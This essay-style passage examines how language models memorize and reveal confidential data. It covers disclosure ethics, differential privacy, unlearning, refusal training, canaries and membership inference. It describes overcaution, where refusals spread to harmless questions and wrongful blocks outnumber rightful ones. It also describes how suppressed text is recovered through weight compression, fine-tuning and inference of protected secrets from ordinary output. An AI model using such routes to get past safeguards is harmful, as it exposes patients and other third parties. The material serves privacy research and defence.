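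In a harder case, a user says she is a paramedic and asks whether an unconscious patient is allergic to a particular drug. A correct answer might save his life, but if the model has confused him with a namesake, or remembers a record that is five years out of date, "no allergy" might kill him. The psychologist in *Tarasoff* had talked to his patient, Poddar, while the model has only a fragment of text that it can't check. It should say that it can't be a reliable source for this and direct her to the patient's emergency contacts or the hospital. A wrong warning is less dangerous than a wrong reassurance, so there is a case for letting the model say that she should treat an allergy as possible, though that would be good advice about any unconscious stranger, whatever the model remembers.

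The process specification provides a more realistic exception. Suppose a user describes running a machine at a temperature that, according to the leaked document, can shatter one of its parts. The model can warn that the temperature may be dangerous and tell the user to stop until the manufacturer has confirmed a safe limit. It doesn't have to recite the rest of the document or say where the warning came from. If the model's memory is wrong, the user loses some production, but staying silent could lead to someone's death. The case for disclosure is therefore strongest when the warning is worth heeding even if the model's memory might be wrong.

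### Evidence of wrongdoing

English courts have long accepted that the public interest can justify disclosing a confidence. In *Lion Laboratories v Evans* (1984), two former employees gave a newspaper internal documents casting doubt on a device police used to breath-test drivers. The Court of Appeal allowed the newspaper to publish without requiring proof that the company had done anything wrong, because drivers might be convicted on inaccurate readings. In *Spycatcher*, Lord Goff added that the public interest may justify telling only the police or another authority that can investigate, rather than the press.

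American law protects some publishers even when their material was obtained illegally. In 1993 an unknown person illegally recorded a mobile phone call between two officials of a Pennsylvania teachers' union, one of whom talked about blowing off the front porches of school board members' homes. The head of a local taxpayers' group found the tape in his mailbox and gave it to Frederick Vopper, a radio host, who broadcast it. In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the US Supreme Court held by six votes to three that the First Amendment protected the broadcast, because Vopper had no part in the illegal recording and the conversation was a matter of public concern. The court left open whether the same protection would cover trade secrets or purely private gossip. The ruling would therefore offer limited help to someone who published the hardening temperatures, and less to someone who published the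 patient's diagnosis.

Whistleblower provisions are narrower still. US federal trade secret law gives individuals immunity if they disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of the law. The European Union's trade secrets directive protects people who reveal misconduct, wrongdoing or illegal activity if they acted to protect the general public interest. A chatbot that reveals a secret to any user who asks is not making a confidential report to an official, and it would be hard to say what its purpose was.

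Suppose the leaked specification contains a note showing that the manufacturer skipped a legally required safety test, and a journalist asks a model about the company's safety record. The manufacturer has a very weak claim to keep that note secret, but the model may get the note wrong. A false accusation could sound as well documented as a true one, as when ChatGPT cited a nonexistent article in accusing Jonathan Turley. By contrast, the newspaper in *Lion Laboratories* had the documents and could ask experts to read them.

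The model can still search for published reports, explain which tests the law requires for such a part, and suggest that the journalist ask the regulator for the results. That last suggestion may hint at what the model remembers, but the hint is justified here, and the regulator's answer won't depend on the model's memory. If the journalist already has the leaked document, the model can help analyse it. So the exception for wrongdoing works much better when a human brings the evidence.

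A model's caution could help wrongdoers hide, especially if the company has had every copy of the document taken offline. But a developer that kept a record of its training sources could give an investigator the actual document, which would be far better evidence than the model's recollection and would leave the decision to people who can be held to account. Similarly, the January 2026 constitution tells Claude to basically rule out reporting wrongdoing to outsiders without authorisation, at least for now, because Askell and colleagues don't yet trust its judgement in such cases.

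### Four dispositions a developer could choose

A developer has to train a general disposition into a model, because it can't write a separate answer for every person whose information the model has absorbed. There are at least four candidate dispositions.

Letting a model repeat whatever it has memorized, and leaving the law to deal with people who misuse it, is a reasonable policy for properly public information but a bad one for the three invented cases. Under this policy, the model would never withhold an advertised number or obstruct a journalist, and third parties could easily find out what it had memorized about them. But they would also suffer nearly all the harm. The patient would have to sue strangers after the damage was done, and he probably couldn't identify them. The manufacturer might lose its secret before it learned of the leak.

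Another option is to refuse by category, so that the model never gives out a private person's phone number, home address or diagnosis, whatever the user says. Users can't get around such a rule by claiming an emergency, and testers can easily check whether the model follows it. The question triggers the refusal whether or not the model has the information, so the rule also suits non-committal answers. Askell and colleagues, who generally prefer judgement to rules, accept that firm rules make sense when mistakes would be serious, when judgement may not be reliable enough, or when flexibility would give people a reason to manipulate the model. All three conditions hold for the hacked medical record.

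However, rules that cover whole categories of information can block useful answers. A rule against stating anyone's diagnosis would prevent a model from explaining that Franklin Roosevelt was paralysed, and a rule against giving exact manufacturing temperatures would make it much less useful to engineers. Training a model on narrow rules can also affect its behaviour elsewhere. Askell and colleagues worry that a model trained to follow a rule even when doing so helps nobody may come to see itself as caring more about protecting itself than about the person it is talking to.

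A model that judges by context would avoid many of these mistakes. It would consider the information's apparent source, who is asking, and what harm an answer could do, much as contextual integrity recommends. It could give out the plumber's number and withhold the choir member's. But it would have to judge from a few lines of text that the user may have written to deceive it. Its answers would also vary between conversations, and if they depended on what it remembered, its refusals would give secrets away. Teaching good judgement is also difficult. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in OpenAI's Spec have obvious answers, so they don't teach a model how to handle hard cases.

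The last option is for the developer to remove the information before training, or make the model forget it afterwards, so that the model has nothing to recall. This is the only option that deals with all four acts. A model that never learned the patient's diagnosis can't state it, confirm it from memory or use it silently, and if it denies knowing the diagnosis, the denial is true. It doesn't need to recognise liars, and nobody can recover the diagnosis by removing the refusals from a downloaded copy.

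To remove confidential information from the training data, the developer has to find it first, and a search thorough enough to catch every leaked specification would probably also discard legitimate engineering documents. Deleting a leaked document also deletes any evidence of wrongdoing in it. And a model with nothing to recall can still look up the choir's page, infer the patient's epilepsy from his posts about driving, or invent a number that happens to belong to a real person. The model would still need some other disposition to decide how to handle that information.

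## Making a model forget or keep silent

A developer can deal with confidential information by changing the training data, by limiting how much any one text affects the weights, or by altering the finished model and checking its answers. The methods applied earliest are the most thorough, but the developer has to use them before anyone has complained. The clinic patient will probably learn that a model has memorized his record only after the model is on sale.

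### Filtering and deduplicating the data

The simplest filter leaves out whole sources. A crawler that skips sites distributing hacked files avoids the patient's record without having to identify it as a medical record. This fails once other sites have copied the file, so developers also search the text itself. Google removed "certain personal information" and other sensitive data from Gemma 2's training text, according to *VaultGemma* (2025), a technical report on a later model.

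Text filters work best on information with a fixed format, such as phone numbers, though they can miss digits spelled out as words. Most secrets have no fixed format. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) gives the example of Alice, who tells Bob in a message that she is getting divorced. Deleting her messages from the training data doesn't remove the secret, because Bob has told Charlie. Bob has also asked Alice about custody of her children, which reveals the divorce without mentioning it. A filter would have to interpret the context to flag that question as sensitive.

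A filter for phone numbers would remove the choir member's number along with those of plumbers who advertise. Losing the plumbers' numbers matters little, since a chatbot can look them up on the web. A filter for clinical notes could remove the patient's record, but it might also discard published case reports that doctors learn from. The process specification is the hardest to filter out because it looks like any other engineering document.

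Deduplication, which removes repeated copies of a text, doesn't require anyone to decide what is confidential. If a hundred sites have copied the clinic's files and the developer keeps one copy, the model is much less likely to memorize them. Memorization rises more than proportionally with the number of copies, so even a filter that misses 5 of the 100 copies should reduce the risk by more than 95%.

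But deduplication removes only identical or nearly identical texts. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* shows that a secret can be repeated constantly and still be secret. Its example is the Panama Papers, a leak of financial documents that more than 300 journalists worked on for over a year before publishing anything. If a developer had trained a model on the journalists' emails, deduplication would have left hundreds of differently worded messages about the same suspects. Deduplication that compares whole documents also misses a phone number that appears three times on one page.

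### What differential privacy promises

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect the trained model, whatever the record contains. Let A be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one of them has an extra record. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible trained models,

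Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

For example, S could be the set of all models that would tell a stranger the patient's diagnosis. The probability of getting such a model with his record included can then be at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus a small allowance δ. Lower values of ε and δ give more protection. If both were zero, no record could make a difference, so the model would learn nothing.

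*Private Ad Modeling with DP-SGD* (2022) describes the most common way to train a neural network under this limit. The software calculates separately how each record would change the weights and shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed maximum. It then combines the changes, adds random noise to hide what any one record contributed, and updates the weights.

Suppose ε is 2 and δ is 1.1 in ten billion. If a model trained without the choir's page has one chance in ten billion of producing the woman's ten-digit number on a given attempt, a model trained with it has less than one chance in a billion. This strong protection holds even if the person asking knows everything else in the training data.

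The guarantee depends on what counts as one record. *A General Approach to Adding Differential Privacy to Iterative Training Procedures* (2018) explains that developers usually protect either a single training example or everything that came from one user. Neither corresponds to a secret. Protecting everything the woman or the patient wrote wouldn't cover their information, because the choir wrote the page with her number on it and the doctor wrote the patient's notes.

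If a secret appears in k records, the factor e^ε becomes e^(kε), and the allowance δ grows too. With ten copies of the choir's page, the upper limit on the model's chance of producing the number rises from less than one in a billion to about 6%. With twelve copies the limit exceeds 100%, so there is no longer any guarantee. The real chance is usually well below the limit, but a developer that relies on differential privacy does so for the guarantee, which is lost for the widely copied secrets that models are most likely to memorize.

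### VaultGemma

In September 2025 Google released VaultGemma, a model with one billion weights and at the time the largest open model trained with differential privacy from the start. Google used the values in the example above, an ε of at most 2 and a δ of at most 1.1 in ten billion, and counted each sequence of 1,024 tokens as one record. Sinha and McKenna (2025) write in Google's announcement that if a fact occurs in only one sequence, the model "essentially does not know that fact", but that it can generally provide a fact that many sequences contain.

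Some documents appeared up to seven times in VaultGemma's training data, because Google used its better sources more often. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record. For a secret in a document that appeared seven times, the factor is e¹⁴, or about 1.2 million, instead of 7.4. A long medical file would have a similar problem even if it appeared only once, because the software would split it into several sequences that might each name the patient.

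Google tested VaultGemma on about a million passages from its training data, giving it 50 tokens of each and checking whether it produced the next 50. It reproduced none of them, even approximately, whereas every Gemma model trained without differential privacy reproduced some.

Diwan, Wang and Alabi object in *Extractable Memorization from Differentially Private Large Language Model* that most passages in such a sample probably appear only once, and models rarely memorize those. They instead tested about 14,500 passages that occur at least five times in the Pile, a public collection of text. VaultGemma completed 7.6% of them exactly, compared with 10.7% for a Llama model of the same size and 10.9% for a Gemma 2 model twice as large. Differential privacy therefore reduced memorization of repeated passages by only about a third. Google's test was still informative, since the other Gemma models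 did reproduce text in it.

The privacy protection greatly reduced performance. VaultGemma answered 11% of the questions correctly on TriviaQA, a test of general knowledge, while the ordinary Gemma 3 model of the same size answered 40%. Gemma 3 also has a newer design, so privacy may not account for the whole difference. Google compares VaultGemma's usefulness to that of non-private models from about five years earlier.

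A model doesn't necessarily keep silent about facts it failed to learn. Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues (2026), in *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models*, had models write encyclopedia articles and checked the claims in them. In articles about AI, 43% of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 52% for Gemma 3. In science articles, the figures were 40% and 50%. The noise seems to shift probability from correct tokens to incorrect ones, so the model makes up what it didn't learn. For third parties, this replaces one harm with another. A model that never learned the pharmacy's phone number may give out one that belongs to someone like Fernando, the Spanish engineer.

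Ramesh and colleagues also trained GPT-2 on invented facts at various levels of privacy. When ε was 13 or lower, it learned none of them, even those it saw 900 times. VaultGemma can evidently learn repeated text at a stricter setting, probably because Google trained it on about half a million sequences at a time, which makes the noise relatively small. Few organisations could afford to train that way.

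A developer can instead use differential privacy only in fine-tuning. This reduced accuracy less in Ramesh and colleagues' experiments, and it would suit a hospital that wants to fine-tune a model on its own records. But it doesn't protect a patient whose record the model memorized during pretraining.

### Unlearning after training

The ideal remedy for a model trained on confidential text is to replace it with one that never saw the text. Unlearning succeeds if the altered model is at least approximately indistinguishable from a new model trained on the same data without that text. *The Term "Machine Unlearning" Is Overused in LLMs* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) argues that the term should be reserved for this. It objects that researchers also use the term for methods that only stop a model from disclosing something, and that they test those methods only by checking that the model no longer discloses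 it.

Retraining the model is the surest method, but it is far too expensive to do for every request. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) mention in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer could save up requests and handle them all in one retraining. Since developers regularly train new models, this is a realistic way to remove the patient's record eventually. Other methods give the same guarantee with less retraining, but the developer has to plan for them before training the original model.

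Most researchers therefore try to adjust the existing weights. Pretraining lowers the loss L = −log P(y | x), where y is a text and x is what comes before it, and so makes the text more probable. Gradient ascent runs this in reverse on the text to be forgotten:

new weights = old weights + η × ∇L

Here ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and η is a small number that sets the size of each step. After enough steps, the model is very unlikely to produce the patient's record. But the loss has no upper limit, so the procedure has no natural stopping point, and it changes weights that the model also uses to produce ordinary sentences. In tests on removing dangerous biology knowledge, *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* (2026) scored the readability of answers the model should still have been able to give. The score fell from 5.53 for the original model to zero after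 gradient ascent.

Negative preference optimization (NPO) fixes part of this problem. It adapts a method that trains models on pairs of better and worse answers, but uses only the worse one, which here is the text to be forgotten. It minimises

L_NPO = (2/β) × log(1 + (P_new(y | x) / P_old(y | x))^β)

averaged over the texts to be forgotten. P_old is the probability that the original model gives the text, P_new is the probability after the changes so far, and β is a setting that the engineer chooses. At the start the two probabilities are equal, and NPO pushes as hard as gradient ascent. As the text becomes less probable, the push weakens. With β = 1, it is down to a fifth of its original strength when the text is one-ninth as probable as before. This makes NPO less destructive, but its readability score in the same biology test was still only 1.71. Engineers usually combine either method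 with further training on text that the model should keep.

Two benchmarks from 2024 have shaped this research. TOFU consists of questions and answers about 200 invented authors. Researchers fine-tune a model on the full set, then try to make it forget 1%, 5% or 10% of the authors. MUSE uses news articles and Harry Potter books and tests whether a model can still quote the text or answer questions about it. Early methods generally either left much of the knowledge in place or damaged the model's other abilities.

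Newer methods do better. *Retain-Neutral Surrogates for Min-Max Unlearning* (2026) reports a method that beat ten others on TOFU's combined score. That score is the harmonic mean of three measures: how much the model has forgotten, how closely it resembles a retrained model when testers try to detect the deleted data, and how useful it remains. One low result pulls a harmonic mean down sharply, so a model with scores of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 gets only about 0.25.

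In both published examples of that method, the model fluently answered a question about an author it had been made to forget, but gave a wrong name. On TOFU this counts as success, since a model that had never read about the author might well guess too. If the question were about a real patient, a confident wrong diagnosis could do as much harm as the true one. A developer that makes a model forget a patient's record should therefore also train it to decline questions about private people's health.

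TOFU is also easier than the patient's case because the researchers wrote the texts about each author themselves, so they know exactly which ones the model learned from. A developer would have to find every copy and paraphrase of the patient's record among trillions of tokens.

### How forgotten text comes back

Engineers often compress a model to run it on cheaper hardware, storing each weight less precisely, for example with 4 bits instead of 16. Unlearning usually changes the weights only slightly, so this rounding can cancel the changes. *Fast Unlearning at Scale via Margin Self-Correction* (2026) calls compression one of the easiest attacks on unlearning because it requires no clever prompts or further training. Somebody who compresses a downloaded model to fit it on a laptop could accidentally restore the patient's record.

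The method in that paper resists compression fairly well. On MUSE's book test, compression slightly lowered the measures of what the model retained. On the news test, it raised the score for quoting forgotten articles from 1.1 to 5.8 and the score for answering questions about them from 19.4 to 28.8. The model still quoted little, but compression restored a fair amount of the forgotten knowledge. *Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (2026) adapts gradient ascent and NPO to resist compression too.

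Further training can also bring back forgotten text, even when the training is unrelated to it. *Not All Change Is Damage* (2026) adds a second stage to existing unlearning methods to prevent this. On TOFU, the extra stage reduced recovery for all four methods tested, both after deliberate retraining to recover the text and after ordinary training in following instructions. It also made the model better at learning new tasks afterwards, which matters because developers won't use a method that makes a model worse for its customers.

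These improvements reduce recovery of the information but don't prevent it entirely. The experiments also used models with at most eight billion weights, and larger models tend to memorize more. The risk is greatest for a developer that publishes its model's weights, since it can't stop anyone from compressing or retraining the model.

### When a model produces what it never saw

Even perfect removal doesn't guarantee that a model won't produce the same content. Bogen and colleagues give the example of a phone number that a developer deletes before retraining. The new model can still generate phone numbers, so it could produce the deleted one. They also imagine someone who asks about a person's health and supplies the person's address and other details. Even with no record of that person, the model may infer the answer from what it learned from data about many similar people.

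The phone number example is correct but rarely matters in practice. A model that knows only the format has about one chance in ten billion of guessing the choir member's number, and a stranger who got it wouldn't know it was hers. The inference about health is much more worrying, because preventing it would mean deciding how many harmless clues to erase, such as the patient's posts about driving.

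Deleting more training data can make a model less useful. Bogen and colleagues point out that a developer trying to remove Spider-Man from an image model could delete the copyrighted pictures but miss photos of people in costume, or delete everything about spiders and comic books and ruin the model for other purposes. A developer that removed every text about hardening metal would protect the leaked temperatures, but the model would lose far too much useful information about metalworking.

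Removing the leaked specification is enough in the manufacturer's case, since anyone is free to work out the temperatures from published handbooks. But a correct guess about the patient's health would still expose him, so the model also needs training in how to handle what it can infer.

### Refusals, filters and judgement

Suppression stops a model from outputting information that its weights may still hold. In refusal training, the developer fine-tunes the model on conversations in which it declines to tell a stranger someone's diagnosis, and can also reward such refusals through reinforcement learning. Refusal training takes far fewer resources than unlearning and needs no list of secrets, since the model learns to recognise a kind of request.

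But a model trained to refuse questions on one topic can start refusing others. *Explainable LLM Unlearning Through Reasoning* includes a method that trains a model to prefer refusals on a dangerous topic. The model's score for declining rose from 0.04 to 4.43, but the specificity of its answers to harmless questions fell from 3.45 to 0.98, a drop that a user would have noticed. Gradient ascent did worse and left nothing usable.

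Wrongful refusals can outnumber rightful ones even when the safeguard is quite accurate. Suppose that 100,000 requests mention a named person, and 100 of them seek something confidential. A safeguard that stops 99% of those and wrongly stops 1% of the rest will block 99 requests correctly and 999 by mistake. It will turn away about ten innocent users, such as the sister who wants first-aid advice, for every person it rightly stops.

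An output filter, which checks answers before users see them, can match exact text very precisely, but it needs something to compare the answers with. When researchers tested Gemini 2.5 Pro on copyrighted books, it often returned an empty response that named the book and the position of the matching passage. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* infers that Google keeps copies of those books to recognise them. A filter for the patient's record would likewise need the record or something derived from it, so the developer would have to keep what the patient wants deleted. Storing a scrambled fingerprint of the text instead helps with long documents, but it protects a ten-digit phone number poorly, because a computer can quickly try all ten billion possibilities unless the fingerprint also depends on a secret key.

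Filters are worse at catching paraphrases. A filter that looks for the patient's name next to "epilepsy" would miss an answer saying that he has seizures and can't drive. The developer can use a second model to judge the meaning of each answer, but that model will also make mistakes.

People usually protect secrets by judging whom to tell, as *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* observes, and seldom by forgetting them. The paper held that the language models of 2022 could not make such judgments. Current models are far better at understanding who is speaking to whom and why, so training them to reason about contextual integrity is now a realistic option.

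Such training needs scenarios in which it is appropriate to share a fact with one recipient but not with another. For example, a patient's treating doctor and then the patient's employer ask a hospital's assistant for the diagnosis. Reinforcement learning can reward the model for telling the doctor and penalise it for telling the employer. If the developer rewarded only silence, the model would score perfectly by refusing everyone, including the doctor. If the scenarios include equal numbers of permitted and forbidden requests, a model that always refuses gets only half of them right, and its wrongful refusals are easy to see.

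This approach works well for information that arrives with its context, such as a file in a hospital's system, but less well for memorized text, which has usually lost its context. A developer can make up for this by training the model to treat a private person's health information as restricted unless something in the conversation shows otherwise.

### Secrets that leak into unrelated writing

Developers can also instruct a model to keep something secret. Two 2026 studies show that this can fail even when the model never states the secret.

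In *Can You Keep a Secret?*, Holtzman and West (2026) gave models a secret word, told them not to reveal or hint at it, and asked for a short story. No story contained the word, but one model whose secret was "violin" described an elegant stringed instrument made of glowing wood. A second model then read pairs of stories and tried to pick the one written with a particular secret in mind. It was right up to 79% of the time, depending on which model wrote the stories, compared with 50% for guessing.

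Stronger instructions didn't solve the problem. When Holtzman and West told the models to avoid anything associated with the word, most of them wrote about things so far from it that the avoidance was itself a clue. A model hiding "patience" wrote about a man who smashed a plate and drove too fast. Readers picked the wrong story more often than chance, so someone who knew about this could reverse their answers. Short jokes didn't reveal the word, largely because the models told the same stock jokes whatever the word was. This supports using fixed wording for refusals.

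*Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2026) tested eight commercial models that had been given secret numbers to protect. The models refused all 160 direct requests for the numbers, but software trained on a model's harmless answers to unrelated requests could often work out the secret. For Claude Opus 4.6, the software recovered two-digit secrets every time and four-digit secrets 82% of the time. Two of the eight models showed no detectable leakage of secrets with four or more digits. Models that avoided the protected number more systematically leaked more, and Claude leaked far more when given a long confidentiality policy than when given a single short sentence.

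The same researchers also looked for personal facts, such as health conditions, that an assistant had stored about fictional users. Their software analyzed Claude's routine writing and detected a fact in about 64% of the cases where it was present, but also reported it in about 32% of cases where it wasn't. That is too unreliable to establish one person's diagnosis, but it could be enough for an insurer to raise the premiums of people who were probably ill.

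In both studies the secret was in the text the model was reading when it wrote. If the choir member's number is instead one of millions of facts in the weights and nobody has mentioned her, there is little reason to expect it to affect a story about a lighthouse, because nothing draws the model's attention to it. Fairoze and colleagues' method also requires knowing the length of the number, and it works only if the instructions single out a particular value to protect. When the instructions only asked the model to be discreet in general, there was nothing for the method to detect.

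The findings matter more once someone mentions the patient by name, because his record may then influence what the model writes about him, though neither study tested this. The findings also give developers a good reason not to protect third parties by listing their secrets in a model's instructions. An instruction such as "Never mention that this man has epilepsy" would include his diagnosis in every conversation, even those unrelated to him.

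### Fine-tuning that restored suppressed books

Ordinary commercial fine-tuning can also undo refusal training. For *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, released in March 2026, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 on a task that a company might choose for a writing assistant. They then tested the models on 81 copyrighted books, by 47 authors, that were not in the fine-tuning data.

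Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced very little, and never more than 26 consecutive words. Afterwards, the models reproduced as much as 85 to 90% of a book, with single passages of more than 460 words. Training on Haruki Murakami's novels alone led the models to reproduce text from books by more than 30 other authors. Training on Virginia Woolf's novels, which are out of copyright, worked about as well. Training on computer-generated stories had little effect, which suggests that fine-tuning brought back text memorized in pretraining rather than merely teaching the models a new skill.

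In the headline figures, a word counts as reproduced if it fell within a match of at least five words in any of 100 attempts per excerpt. When the researchers trained models on one author and tested them on others, the models reproduced 49% of a book on average by this measure, but about three-quarters of that came from matches of five to nine words and only 6% from passages of 50 words or more. The models reproduced much more of some books in long passages. GPT-4o reproduced 69% of *Coraline*, a children's novel by Neil Gaiman, in passages of at least 50 words.

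The clearest evidence that training had suppressed the text without removing it comes from Llama 3.1 405B, because Meta published the weights from before and after it trained the model as an assistant. The earlier version reproduced up to 92% of a book by the same measure. The assistant version reproduced between 10% and 25%, which rose to between 50% and 80% after the researchers fine-tuned it.

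This doesn't show that fine-tuning can recover a medical record that a model saw once. Popular books exist in many copies, and the models reproduced more of the books that had more ratings on the review site Goodreads. Models seldom memorize text that appears only once, and fine-tuning can't restore what the weights never stored. A book also gives researchers thousands of chances to find a match, while a patient's diagnosis may be a single line.

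Personal information may still be at risk, though. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* cites two studies that found a similar effect when the fine-tuning data contained personal details, and Xiong and colleagues describe another in which targeted fine-tuning made a model leak more sensitive information from its pretraining. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer records might therefore unintentionally make it reveal other people's details.

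The number of copies of the patient's file in the training data probably matters more for him than how firmly the model has learned to refuse. If the model memorized his file, refusal training protects him only while nobody retrains the model. A developer that lets customers fine-tune its model should therefore filter the answers from their versions too, and should delete every copy of the file it can find before training the next model.

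## How to check what a model remembers and what it will reveal

A developer that has deleted the clinic's files and trained its model to refuse requests for them may want to tell the patient that his record is safe. "Safe" could mean that the model doesn't contain the record, that nobody can readily make the model reveal it, or that the model doesn't reveal it in ordinary use. Each claim needs its own evidence, because a model that never reveals the record in ordinary use might still produce it for someone who types the opening lines of the file.

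The most valuable of these claims is that the model doesn't contain the information, and the simplest evidence for it is a search of the training data. If the developer kept the data and finds neither the patient's name nor any phrase from his file, the model has nothing to recall except any paraphrases the search missed. If the search finds copies, the developer still has to measure whether the model memorized them, since models store only a small part of what they train on.

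### Canaries and exposure

A canary is an invented secret that a developer places in training data so that testers can check whether the model memorized it. *The Secret Sharer* (Carlini, Liu and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method, along with a measure called exposure.

Suppose the developer invents a patient, gives him a random six-digit file number and adds his record to the training data. After training, a tester computes the probability that the model gives to every possible six-digit number after the words "his file number is", and ranks the numbers from most to least probable. Then

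exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret)

There are a million six-digit numbers, and log₂ of a million is about 19.9. If the true number ranks first, its exposure is 19.9 − 0 = 19.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks 1,000th, its exposure is about 10 bits. A model that learned nothing about the number would rank it at random, typically near the middle, which gives about 1 bit. Each additional bit halves the number of guesses someone needs if they try the most probable numbers first.

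Ranking possible completions by the probability the model gives them can detect memorization that ordinary outputs don't show. Carlini and colleagues trained a small model on financial news plus the sentence "The random number is 281265017". Of the billion possible nine-digit numbers, the model gave this one the highest probability, about 15 times that of the runner-up, which differed by a single digit. But anyone who typed "The random number is" and took the most probable digit at each step would have gotten a number starting with 0.

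Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, a Google product that completes sentences in emails and was trained on millions of users' messages. They inserted invented phrases into the training data between one and 10,000 times. They detected no memorization of the rarest phrases. Those inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, which made them about 1,000 times as probable as a random phrase but still far too improbable to extract. This result was reassuring for Smart Compose's users, but it is weak evidence about current models, which are thousands of times larger.

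Results also depend heavily on how the tester plants the canaries. In *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026), Schwarzschild, Thakkar and colleagues at OpenAI fine-tuned a model to sort bank customers' questions by topic. They added invented customers with four-digit reference numbers and trained the model to include the number in its answer. The highest possible exposure for a four-digit number is 13.3 bits. When the question left the number out, the median exposure reached that maximum by 16 appearances. When the question included it, the model could copy the number rather than memorize it, and the median stayed below 1.2 bits even after 64 appearances.

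Canaries that appeared eight times early in training had a median exposure of 3.7 bits, compared with 13.3 bits for those that appeared eight times late in training. This pattern reversed when the changes to the weights shrank during training. Exposure also depended on how often the other canaries appeared. Canaries that appeared four times had a median exposure of 3.4 bits when every canary appeared four times, but 13.3 bits in a run that mixed canaries of different frequencies.

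A developer could therefore get a reassuring result by accident, or by choosing convenient canaries. Schwarzschild and colleagues recommend testing with the secret visible, hidden and replaced by a different one, and varying the timing and the other canaries. A hospital that fine-tunes an assistant on its letters should also match the canaries to the assistant's task. An assistant that learns to rewrite letters already containing the diagnosis may memorize very little, but the risk is much higher if it learns to supply a diagnosis when given only a name.

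Canaries measure how much a training method makes a model memorize, not whether it memorized a particular person's record. To test for a real secret, a tester with access to the model's probabilities can rank it against alternatives. For the choir member's phone number, the tester can use 10,000 random numbers as controls instead of scoring all ten billion possibilities, much as Cooper and colleagues use unseen texts. For the patient, the tester could rank epilepsy among a thousand conditions. Common conditions will rank high after anyone's name, so the tester should repeat the ranking with invented names and check whether epilepsy ranks higher with the patient's.

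*Natural Identifiers for Privacy and Data Audits in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to audit finished models that contain no planted canaries. The method compares identifiers that already occur in the training data with strings created after training, so nobody has to retrain the model. The Pile contains more than 30,000 types of these identifiers. Auditors can therefore check a developer's training process even if the developer never planned for an audit, but the method doesn't test the patient's own record.

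### Membership inference

Outsiders usually can't search a developer's training data, but they can try membership inference, which uses a model's behaviour to judge whether a particular text was in that data. A simple version computes the probability the model assigns to the text and classifies the text as training data if that probability is above some threshold. Researchers usually grade these tests by AUC, the chance that a test gives a randomly chosen training text a higher score than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. Random guessing gets 0.5, and a perfect test gets 1.

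Some studies reported scores around 0.8 for language models, but *Excess Separability* (2026) argues that these results largely reflect how researchers chose the texts. If all the training texts are older than all the others, a program can tell the two groups apart by their wording without using the model.

Two large studies avoided this problem and got modest results. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, used one of the strongest known methods, which trains many comparison models, some with the text in question and some without. They trained more than 4,000 models of up to a billion weights. Under realistic training conditions, the AUC never reached 0.7. When they halved the training data for one small model and trained on it twice, the AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.74, so repetition makes membership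 easier to detect.

*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods for detecting whether a text was in a model's training data, using open models with up to 32 billion weights. The researchers matched training texts and outside texts for vocabulary, and where possible for date and quality, and removed outside texts that overlapped heavily with the training data. The best methods averaged a score of 0.68. One of them compares the model's prediction error with how far an ordinary compression program can shrink the text. When the researchers deliberately mismatched the groups, scores moved by as much as 0.42, enough to make results no better than guessing look like strong evidence.

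For the patient, a score of 0.68 is weak evidence about whether his record was in the training data. Even if it was, it may not have left a usable trace in the weights. Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between how well they could detect that a text was in the training data and whether they could extract it. A model can also learn a secret without training on the original record. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) notes that a paraphrase may keep the sensitive information without matching the original text.

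*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that the patient couldn't use membership inference to prove that a developer trained on his file. To be convincing, he would have to show that the test rarely gives a positive result for models that weren't trained on the file. That would require retraining a large model many times without the file, which is too expensive for anyone to do.

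They allow an exception for canaries, because chance alone then determines the false alarm rate. The manufacturer could print a random six-digit reference number in its process specification. A model that wasn't trained on the document would have a one-in-a-million chance of ranking that number first among the million possibilities. If the document leaks and a model does rank it first, that would be good evidence that the developer trained on the document, though not that the model can recite the hardening temperatures.

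### What models output without an attack

Propensity is how often a model does something in ordinary use. Most memorization research measures extraction instead. Extraction results may greatly overstate how often ordinary users will see someone's secret, and they could also miss text that the model reveals without any attack.

In *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026) measured both what models remember and what they will reveal, using a method called PropMe. They tested three models whose developers have published all the pretraining data: Comma, which has 7 billion weights; DFM Decoder, which is Comma with further training on mostly Danish text; and OLMo 3, which has 32 billion weights. They gave the models several kinds of input, including no text, everyday sentences written by volunteers, and the first 50 tokens of real training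 documents, a standard extraction method. For each kind, they collected 10,000 outputs and searched the full training data for matching passages. The largest collection has about six trillion tokens. Searching all the data let them confirm directly that a passage was in it, without having to infer this from the model's behaviour.

The table gives the share of outputs that contained a passage of at least 50 tokens copied word for word from the training data. DFM Decoder appears twice because Barmina and colleagues checked it against both its English and its Danish data.

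| Model and training data | No prompt | Everyday sentences | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma, English | 17.7% | 0.9% | 13.6% |
| DFM Decoder, English | 1.9% | 0.6% | 11.4% |
| DFM Decoder, Danish | 11.0% | 0.4% | 10.1% |
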